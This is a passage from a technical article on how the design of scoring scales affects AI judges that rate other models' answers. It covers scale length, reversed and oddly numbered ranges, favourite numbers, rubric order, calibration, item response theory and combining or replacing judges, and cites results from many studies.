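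Four other judges compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated highest. At the 50% level, models trained on answers chosen with the 1–5 scale had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on randomly chosen answers, depending on the judge. The gain was 4 to 9 points with the 0–100 scale and 3 to 9 points with accept or reject.

But the experiment found no clear order among the formats. No format beat another under more than one of the four judges. This was true even though the formats led to different selections of answers, with the sets from two formats overlapping by an average of only 2% at the 10% level. Many different selections may be good enough to produce the same improvement.

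The formats could still differ by a modest amount. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points, and the accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and selection level. Those 12 results are not independent, because the four judges evaluated the same models. All the training data came from DeepSeek's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a judge as biased as Nemotron.

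### Matching people's scores or ranking answers

The results of the two main experiments can both be right because the experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores matched people's scores. Gondara and colleagues tested whether a judge ranked answers to the same prompt in the same order as GPT-4 did.

Suppose people give three answers 70, 72 and 74 out of 100. On a 0–100 scale, a judge gives them 80, 82 and 84. On a 1–5 scale, it gives each a 4, which converts to 75 out of 100. The five-point scores are closer to people's, with an average error of 3 points instead of 10, but only the 0–100 scores put the answers in the right order. In a collection as varied as Li and colleagues', shifting every score by 10 points lowers the ICC, but missing differences as small as those between 70 and 74 hardly affects it.

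The studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues found only a small gap between 0–5 and 0–100, and they allowed fractional scores, which would have prevented many of the ties that hurt the five-point scale in the other experiment. Gondara and colleagues changed the wording as well as the number of points. Their five-point scale described every point, while their 0–100 scale described only the two ends. Their reference was GPT-4, so their results don't show which format would best match people's rankings.

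For ranking, a longer scale is safer because a shorter one gives more answers the same score, and no correction can recover the order of tied answers. If a longer scale's scores are all 10 points too high, a developer can measure the difference against a sample of human ratings and subtract it.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

A pass-or-fail verdict is the shortest possible scale, and it doesn't show how strict the judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ten models checked answers to difficult questions against a correct answer. They were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. On questions where nearly all the judge designs agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by failing right ones. Two such judges would give the same model different pass rates.

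Many developers ask the judge for a separate verdict on each of several criteria. Ten yes-or-no criteria with equal weight give 11 possible totals, so a checklist produces far fewer ties than one overall yes-or-no verdict. Finer scores for each criterion can still help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with 0–10 scores for each criterion on medical and scientific questions. The 0–10 scores produced fewer tied totals in all eight settings, and repeated runs agreed more often in seven of them.

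However, the 0–10 scores were not more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, was less accurate with 0–10 scores in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three larger models. Models trained with its 0–10 scores still did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer ties gave the training method more to learn from, because the method depends on differences between answers to the same prompt.

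Pass-or-fail verdicts can also miss changes in a model during training. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and four answers have hidden scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. If training moves every score 50% further from the pass mark, the scores become 3, 4.5, 7.5 and 9. The bad answers are now worse and the good ones better, but every verdict stays the same. Adding a third grade for partly meeting the criterion, covering scores from 3.5 to 6, would reveal the change, because the first answer would fall from that grade to a fail.

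Cole tested this with a judge that scored answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria. Stretching the scores for one criterion at a time never changed the pass-or-fail results, but it changed the three-grade results in all 14 cases. The stretches were artificial, and Cole's proof that three grades are enough to detect any such stretch assumes normally distributed scores. Adding a third grade also doesn't reveal a flattering style that raises the scores on all criteria the way a real improvement would. Even a continuous scale can't distinguish that style from a real improvement, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as known correct answers.

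A middle grade is useful only if the developer decides carefully how to count it. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges of AI agents' actions with verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1, then converted each 0.5 to a pass or fail, whichever was correct. This rewarded judges for being unsure, and the new ranking of the judges had almost no correlation with the original (0.03). The result shows the effect of that rule, not how the judges would have ranked if they had been asked for a pass or fail from the start.

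## Do the numbers and words on a scale sway the verdict?

A rubric pairs each level of quality with a symbol, as in "5 = excellent". A judge that follows only the meaning should choose the same level whatever the symbol. But German adults surveyed by Schwarz and colleagues rated their lives differently when the scale ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10. Researchers have tried similar changes on AI judges.

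### Reversing the scale

Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent, and left the rest of the prompt alone. They then mapped the scores back:

restored score = lowest possible score + highest possible score − score given

Subtracting a score on a reversed five-point scale from 6 converts it back to the normal scale. Suppose a judge gives a good answer a 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it should give the same answer a 2, which converts back to 4. If it gives another 4 because it associates high numbers with good answers, that converts back to 2.

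Because judges change some scores on a plain rerun, even at temperature 0, the researchers also ran the normal scale twice and measured how often each judge gave exactly the same score:

reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and a reversed run

The table shows the results for five of the seven judges on the SummEval news summaries. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

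| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score after reversal | Reversal effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma was more sensitive to the numbers than GPT-5.4, though each changed just under a fifth of its scores after the reversal. Gemma changed only 2.3% of its scores on a plain rerun, so the reversal caused most of its changes. GPT-5.4 changed 13.8% on a rerun, so the reversal added little.

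Reversal added disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, where the two agreement rates were the same. The effect exceeded 2 percentage points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the whole confidence interval was above zero.

The measure counts a one-point change the same as a four-point change, and it takes the rerun baseline only from the normal scale. When Chanwoo Kim and colleagues also reran the reversed scale for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval, the judge repeated its scores slightly less often than on the normal scale. Averaging the two baselines reduced the effect from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so the choice of baseline explains little of the effect.

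Six of the seven judges were least affected when they rated whether a summary agreed with its article, and most affected when they rated coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge can check facts against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence. However, that doesn't explain the results on BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question, where safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

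### Averaging both directions

A developer can have the judge score each answer on the normal scale and again on a reversed one, map the reversed score back, and average the two. Suppose an answer deserves a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, but the judge favours high numbers and gives it a 4. On the reversed scale it again gives a 4, which maps back to 2, so the average is 3. The errors cancel completely only if the judge favours high numbers equally on both scales.

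Compared with a single normal run, averaging the two directions raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on pairs of answers in 17 of 21. But averaging any two runs reduces noise and breaks ties, so a fairer comparison is with the average of two normal runs. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues made that comparison for four open judges on five benchmarks. Averaging the two directions was clearly better in only 4 of the 20 cases and clearly worse in 2. Three of the four gains and both losses were with Gemma.

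Gemma's results on RewardBench suggest that the reversed scale doesn't simply confuse judges and that their normal scores can be flawed too. Mixing directions beat two normal runs by 2.8 percentage points there but beat two reversed runs by only 0.2, so the reversed scale was about 2.7 points more accurate than the normal one. On SummEval, the normal scale was slightly better.

The scale's direction can also affect how a judge ranks models. When GPT-4o-mini ranked models on BiGGen-Bench, the rankings from the two directions had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. However, five of the seven judges produced the same ranking in both directions.

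### Odd ranges and endpoints

The numeric range can also change a judge's scores when higher still means better. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Doyun Kim, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini write answers to benchmark questions and score each answer on 13 numeric ranges. They converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale. On ArenaHard, the average was 97.4 when the judge scored from 0 to 5, and 93.3 when it scored from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. It fell to 89.9 on a deliberately strange range, 0.74 to 1.48.

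The researchers varied the endpoints to find out what made a range troublesome. The last column of this table shows how many scores moved more than 10 points from their value on the 0–100 scale.

| Range | Most common score | Converted to 0–100 | Scores that moved by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
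| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 100 | 12.1% |

The first four ranges are equally wide, so width can't explain the differences between them. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, apparently treating the round number as the top mark, and those answers lost 20 points after conversion. A top mark that isn't a round number does little harm if the nearest round number is almost as high. For example, on the range from 1.3 to 2.04, a 2.0 still converts to about 95. The figure for 3.7 to 4.7 depends heavily on the cut-off, since a 4.6 is exactly 10 points below full marks. Only 22.7% of the scores on that range moved by more than 20 points.

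Scores shifted less between scales when the researchers told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On mathematics problems scored on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from their value on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On ArenaHard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when an open-ended answer is perfect. Listing every allowed score helped less, reducing the share to 25.4% on the mathematics problems and 93.7% on ArenaHard.

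The language of the instructions mattered too. With English instructions, 28.8% of ArenaHard scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges, compared with 53.8% with Korean instructions for the same English answers.

Doyun Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on these two ranges, using science and mathematics questions with known answers. The share of scores that changed by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger judges were generally steadier, but size alone predicted steadiness poorly. The share was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen3 8B was steadier than Qwen3 32B.

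### Subjective and checkable tasks

Across all the ranges, GPT-5-mini's scores moved more than 10 points from their 0–5 value in 19.9% of cases on tasks that Doyun Kim and colleagues classed as requiring judgment, and in 11.8% of cases on tasks with checkable answers. But the judgment group includes IFEval, which had the highest rate of any benchmark (26.0%), and a program can check many of the explicit instructions IFEval tests. Moving it to the checkable group would narrow the difference considerably, with averages of 17.9% and 14.6%.

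The test also had no baseline for how often scores change when the same prompt is rerun. In the reversal experiment, GPT-5-mini repeated its exact score on a SummEval summary only 79.6% of the time, so some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the range. The shifts in average scores are better evidence, because random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers.

GPT-5-mini scored answers from eight models on six ranges. On both benchmarks tested, the models ranked in the same order on every range. A developer can therefore compare scores from one range, even an odd one, more safely than scores from two different ranges.

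### Negative numbers

Scales from 0 to 10 and from −5 to 5 have the same number of whole-number steps. Measured out of 100, GPT-5-mini's average scores were higher on the −5 to 5 scale by 4.3 points on ArenaHard, 5.0 on WildBench (a set of real user requests) and 6.9 on WritingBench. On the mathematics and science questions, the averages differed by at most 2 points. The German adults' ratings had shifted in the same direction.

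Jo and colleagues found that negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. The low end of a toxicity scale means that toxicity is absent, unlike the low end of a film review scale, which means that the review is negative. The five judges seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", although every prompt described the low end, middle and high end of the scale. On a scale from −5 to 5, a score of 0 puts a harmless comment in the middle. A mildly toxic comment with a score of 2 converts to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is in the top third.

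Across all three tasks, adding or removing negative numbers moved 20.3% of texts into a different third of the scale. Changing one feature of the scale moved 29–40% of texts for toxicity, the highest of the three tasks, and 8–10% for sentiment. As with the changes of range, some of this movement is probably random variation.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports the same problem in ten judges. On a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, they overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Longer prompts that described each score reduced the error. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a rubric made almost no difference. Their rubric divided toxicity into several aspects, each with its own score. This may explain the conflict, because the judge had more to consider but no more information about what each number meant. For toxicity and similar qualities, the simplest fix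 is a scale that starts at 0.

### Do judges have favourite numbers?

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured number preferences without giving the judge anything to evaluate. They asked five small open models for a random integer within the range of the scale, using ten wordings of the request, and averaged the probability of each number. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends, and Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral 7B often favoured 1.

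The researchers then used these preferences to correct the judge's score probabilities:

corrected weight = original probability × (equal share / random-number probability)^λ

The equal share is 1 divided by the number of possible scores, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The last step rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 40% chance of a 3 and a 60% chance of a 4, for an expected score of 3.6. When asked for a random number, it picks 3 with 10% probability and 4 with 30%. At λ = 1, the correction triples the weight of 3 relative to 4. The probabilities of 3 and 4 become 67% and 33%, and the expected score drops to 3.3. Choosing λ requires some examples with human ratings, and the method works only if the developer can see the judge's probabilities.

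The judges' number preferences changed when the random-number prompt included the evaluation instructions. Correcting for these task-specific preferences usually worked better. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the five judges. The rival method, contextual calibration, estimates the preferences by asking the judge to score an empty input such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random numbers with task instructions | Contextual calibration |
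|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Summary coherence | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges gained 0.02 on average.

The correction did little for helpfulness because most of the judges gave nearly every answer a 3 out of 4, yet showed no preference for 3 when they picked random numbers. Correcting for the other numbers made 3 even more likely. The rubric's wording may partly explain why the judges gave so many 3s. It described a 3 as a helpful answer that "could be slightly more comprehensive", which fits many answers, and reserved 4 for a perfect one. If so, the judges chose 3 because of its meaning, which a correction for favourite numbers can't fix.

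### Letters, Roman numerals and rubric order

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. In separate tests, they kept the numbers but listed the best level first or shuffled the levels. These tests changed only the order of the levels in the prompt, so 5 was still the best score, unlike on a reversed scale.

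The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen-Bench for the strongest and the smallest of the five judges. The last two columns cover all five judges on two benchmarks with human ratings, for a total of ten cases.

| Change | GPT-4o scores changed | Qwen3-8B scores changed | Cases with a higher correlation with people | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 18.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 | −0.002 |
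| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% | 3 of 10 | −0.021 |
| Best level first | 23.6% | 46.2% | 8 of 10 | +0.009 |
| Shuffled levels | 22.6% | 34.9% | 3 of 10 | −0.008 |

Some of these scores would have changed even with the original prompt, which the researchers didn't rerun. They recommend unconventional formats such as letters, but the correlations give little support for that, since letters helped as often as they hurt. Listing the best level first did better, although the average gain is small.

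*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question and tests for position bias among its options. Six open judges scored each text with ten orderings of a five-level rubric, which put every score in every position twice. A judge that ignored position would choose each position about 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for any position.

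Telling the judges to ignore the order barely changed the bias, and writing the rubric as a paragraph instead of a list made it about a fifth stronger. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest when the scale had three or five levels, and it was often strongest with two or nine.

In 8 of 12 cases, scores averaged over ten different orderings correlated better with human ratings than scores averaged over ten runs of one ordering, and they never did clearly worse. Random orderings worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Three balanced orderings gave about 70% of the gain, and five gave 87%. Some of this gain may come from averaging rather than from removing position bias, because ten runs of one prompt at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so averaging them changes little.

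When a prompt asks for scores on several qualities at once, the order of the qualities also affects the scores. The effect was significant for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. In the largest case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one quality of the SummEval summaries differed by 0.80 points out of 5 depending on where that quality appeared in the list. Scoring each quality in a separate prompt avoids this but takes more calls.

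### Words against numbers

The clearest comparison of words and numbers comes from search. In *Beyond Yes and No*, Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) had a Google model, FLAN PaLM2 S, judge the relevance of the top 100 documents that an ordinary search had found for each query in eight datasets. They gave each relevance phrase a value, such as 0 for "Not Relevant", 1 for "Somewhat Relevant" and 2 for "Highly Relevant", and ranked the documents by expected score. The measure of ranking quality runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top.

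| Options | Average ranking quality |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.477 |
| Two phrases | 0.479 |
| Three phrases | 0.499 |
| Four phrases | 0.497 |
| Numbers 0 to 2 | 0.477 |
| Numbers 0 to 4 | 0.502 |

On three-level scales, phrases beat numbers on average and on seven of the eight datasets. Unlike a bare 1, a phrase such as "Somewhat Relevant" makes clear what the middle level means. But numbers from 0 to 4 did as well as the phrases, so a developer may be able to get the same benefit by adding levels to a numeric scale. Quality declined on the longer scales of 0 to 9 and 0 to 10.

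The phrases seem to have helped by changing how the model read the documents. Ranking by the probability of "Highly Relevant" alone gave the same quality, 0.50, as using all three phrases' probabilities, so the middle phrase helped just by being in the prompt. Ranking only by the option the model chose, which often produces ties, lowered quality to 0.40 with the three phrases and 0.44 with the numbers 0 to 4.

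This is weak evidence for choosing between words and numbers. The main comparison used one model from 2023 on one kind of task, and it compared levels that had descriptions with numbers that had none. A fairer test would give both scales the same descriptions and change only the label the judge writes. The experiments with letters come closer to that, and letters had no consistent effect on accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares a 1–10 scale with ten phrases, but its models rated their own understanding and confidence, not someone else's answer. It uses numbers in its main experiments because earlier work had found them better calibrated.

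### Writing an opinion first

Another approach is to have the judge write its opinion in ordinary language before rating the answer. The judge usually writes both in the same reply, which does not stop the symbols from affecting the score. Judges in the scale-reversal experiment wrote their reasoning first, but reversing the scale still changed their scores. Judges in Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues' test of five-level rubrics wrote feedback first, but the order of the options still changed their scores.

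A developer can separate the two steps completely. The first prompt asks for an opinion and mentions no scale. In a second call, the model reads only the opinion and matches it to one of several descriptions, each with a number the model never sees. For the Moon question, the judge might write that an answer is correct and clear but omits the Moon's orbit. The closest description might be "correct, with a minor omission", which the developer has set to 4. Instead of a second call, a program can measure how similar the opinion is in meaning to each description and average the numbers, giving more weight to the closest matches.

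Hiding the numbers prevents the second call from favouring certain numbers, but it can still favour descriptions by their position, so the developer should shuffle them. The opinion may also leave out how serious a flaw is, and the second call can't recover that without seeing the answer. Running the second call several times on the same opinion shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the conversion. To find out whether the final ratings are more accurate than direct scores, a developer would have to compare both with human ratings.

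## Does the same score mean the same thing across judges and tasks?

Two judges can use the same scale and rubric, yet a 4 from one can indicate a different level of quality than a 4 from the other. The probability that people will prefer one answer over another is easier to check, because a developer can compare it with how often they do. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't predict how often anything will happen, so the developer has to choose an outside standard, such as the average rating people give to the answers the judge scored 7, or the share of those answers that pass a test.

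### Measuring calibration

The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities come to what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability that answer A wins and the outcome, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, so lower scores are better. Suppose a judge gives A a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of winning in four pairs, and A wins all but the third. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.175. A judge that always gives A 100% scores 0.25 because its one mistake has a squared error of 1, and a judge that always gives 50% also scores 0.25.

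The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell pairs apart. A judge that gives A a 75% chance of winning every time is perfectly calibrated on these four pairs and scores 0.19, even though its verdicts don't indicate which pair A will lose. Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The developer groups verdicts by stated probability and averages the gaps between the stated and actual rates. If 100 verdicts at 90% are right 60 times and 100 verdicts at 60% are right 55 times, the gaps are 30 and 5 points, and the error is 17.5 points.

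Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls a judge's randomness, and works on probabilities the judge has already produced:

corrected p = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With T = 2, a 90% probability becomes 75%, and 50% stays at 50%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of human verdicts. No value of T moves a probability across 50%, so the correction never changes the winner.

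### Is the judge severe or noisy?

A judge's scores can differ from people's because the judge is strict or because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of students, can distinguish the two. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a version for graded scales, the graded response model:

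P(score is k or higher) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the hidden quality of the answer, and the threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more. The discrimination α is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. The table shows how likely three invented judges are to give a 4 or 5 to a poor answer (θ = −1) and to a good one (θ = 1).

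| Judge | α | Threshold for a 4 | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Severe | 2 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 62% |

The severe judge gives fewer high scores but still separates the two answers well. On average, the noisy judge gives high scores as often as the ordinary judge, so its average score would not reveal the noise.

Choi and colleagues fitted the model to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge scored the same items with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The model gives each version its own α and thresholds but keeps each item's θ the same across versions. The researchers warn against comparing α and thresholds between judges, because judges use different parts of the scale. A judge that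 gives only 3s, 4s and 5s has two thresholds, while a judge that uses all five scores has four.

They therefore base their two main checks on θ. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that remains after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, and should be at least 0.70. Prompt variation measures how much the spread of quality among items with the same score differs between the prompt versions, and should be no more than 0.10.

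| Judge and quality rated | Prompt variation | Marginal reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fluency of summaries | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, coherence of summaries | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistency of summaries | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, coherence of chatbot answers | 0.25 | 0.40 |

No judge passed both checks on every quality. When the judges rated images, reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but prompt variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

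Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability as a basic weakness of the judge, but the question or the scale can also cause it. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Because all seven had low reliability, the cause more likely lies in the task. For example, nearly every reply may have been understandable. Longer scales improved reliability for other qualities. For naturalness, it rose from 0.57–0.87 on a three-point scale to 0.91–0.95 on a five-point one, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

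Passing both checks doesn't make a judge valid. θ is the quality implied by the judge's own scores, so a judge that favours long answers under all four prompts would pass. The prompt check can also miss a change in severity. If extra line breaks lowered every score by one point, the change would show up only in the thresholds, because the same answers would still be grouped together and the spread within each group would stay the same.

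The researchers then compared the judges with people. For the coherence of summaries, every judge's estimate of quality rose with the human score, though at different rates. For the quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell in places. Choi and colleagues conclude that rescaling may correct the mismatch for summaries, but that for images the judges may be measuring something else. Even for text, individual scores from judges and people correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change that correlation, so much of the disagreement would remain.

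### Which items are hard to judge?

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use a related model that gives each rater an explicit severity:

log(P(score c + 1)/P(score c)) = θ − rater severity − severity for the quality rated − threshold

If one rater is one unit more severe than another, the first rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 2.7 times lower, whatever the summary. Unlike the graded response model, this model has no α, so it assumes that all raters discriminate equally sharply.

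The researchers fitted the model separately to eight people and 17 small open judges who had rated the 1,600 SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They calculated how far each rating was from the one the model predicted for that summary and rater. Residual hardness is the average gap for one quality of one summary.

People and AI judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good (Spearman correlation of 0.37), but hardly at all about which ratings were hard to make (0.09). Weak judges and untrained raters don't explain the difference. When Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

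| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Here "hard" means above the median hardness for that group of raters. The judges had the most trouble with consistency, which requires checking the summary against the article. Features such as a summary's length and the number of figures in it partly predicted which cases would be easy for people but hard for judges, so a developer could use them to choose which cases to send to a person.

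Residual hardness is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the model gives each summary a single quality level for all four ratings. A fluent summary with an obvious factual error should get a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency, and those ratings would count as hard even if every rater agreed on them. Low hardness also doesn't mean the judges are right, because if they all overrated a summary on all four criteria, the model would treat it as a good summary that was easy to rate.

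### What happens when the judge is replaced?

Developers often replace a judge when a newer or larger model comes out. In July 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared eight judges on the same answers. Four were Qwen3 models of increasing size, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

| Dataset | Format | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
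|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Comparison | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | Comparison | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Comparison | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | Three-level rating | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A much larger judge was more accurate on two datasets but not on the other two. The drop in accuracy on Judge's Verdict may be due to chance, since that dataset had only 200 examples. Of 18 single-step upgrades, only two made a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both went from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and the other on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it.

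Equal accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 40% of pairs and favour different models. The audit didn't measure calibration, so it doesn't show how much average ratings change when one judge replaces another. A developer can measure this by having the old and new judges score the same answers. If the new judge averages 0.4 points lower on those answers, a 0.4-point drop in a model's score after the switch probably comes from the change of judge.

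A panel of judges would depend less on any one model, but repeated votes from the same model tend to share errors. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes' errors had a correlation above 0.94. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors.

### Giving sharper judges more weight

The usual way to combine judges gives each the same weight. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, presented a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates how sharply each judge discriminates:

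P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A small σ means the judge responds strongly to differences in strength. If two answers differ in strength by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, while a judge with a σ of 2 prefers it only 62% of the time. The method estimates all the strengths and σ values together from the comparisons, without human verdicts. It needs at least two judges, because with only one, doubling both σ and every strength would leave the predictions unchanged.

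Qian and colleagues tested it with eight open judges of up to 9 billion parameters. To reduce position bias, they first averaged each judge's probabilities over both answer orders. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human ratings on SummEval and on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability, eight judges | 0.452 | 0.546 |
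| Ordinary Bradley-Terry, eight judges | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley-Terry after temperature scaling, eight judges | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Judge-aware Bradley-Terry, eight judges | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry, Gemma 2 9B alone | 0.504 | 0.594 |

The judge-aware model did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though the researchers had chosen the temperatures using human ratings from the test data. But most of the improvement over averaging came from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The panel of eight did barely better than its best member, Gemma. When the researchers used only the winner of each comparison, not its probability, Gemma alone scored higher on Topical-Chat than the judge-aware panel (0.637 vs. 0.602).

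The σ values may be most useful for identifying good judges when no human ratings are available. On SummEval, sharper judges tended to agree better with people (correlation 0.72), though this result is based on eight judges. Sharpness correlated more strongly (0.90) with avoiding cycles of contradictory preferences, so it mainly reflects consistency. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the panel shares a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the combined ranking may keep it. The method also requires the judges' probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

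### Correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

Human ratings of even a small sample can reveal biases that the whole panel shares. Suppose people give 200 randomly chosen answers an average score of 6.9, and the judge gives the same answers an average of 7.6. The developer can subtract 0.7 from the judge's average on the full set. If the difference between the judge's score and the human score for each answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correction has a standard error of about 0.1. The corrected average is fairly accurate, but the score of any one answer may still be 1 or 2 points off.

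Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, applies the same idea to model A's win rate against model B. The developer first scores every answer with a cheap judge and gets trusted verdicts for a small sample of pairs. The next step is to fit a curve that turns the judge's margin, its score for A minus its score for B, into a probability that A wins:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × margin))

The developer applies the curve to all the pairs and averages the probabilities. In Sood's data, b was 4.26 for scores between 0 and 1, so a lead of 0.1 means a 60% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 means an 89% chance.

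The correction can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.1 on four of ten prompts, ties on four and trails by 0.5 on two. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a win rate of 60%. With the curve, A's win rate is (4 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.11)/10, or 46%, because its leads were small and its losses large.

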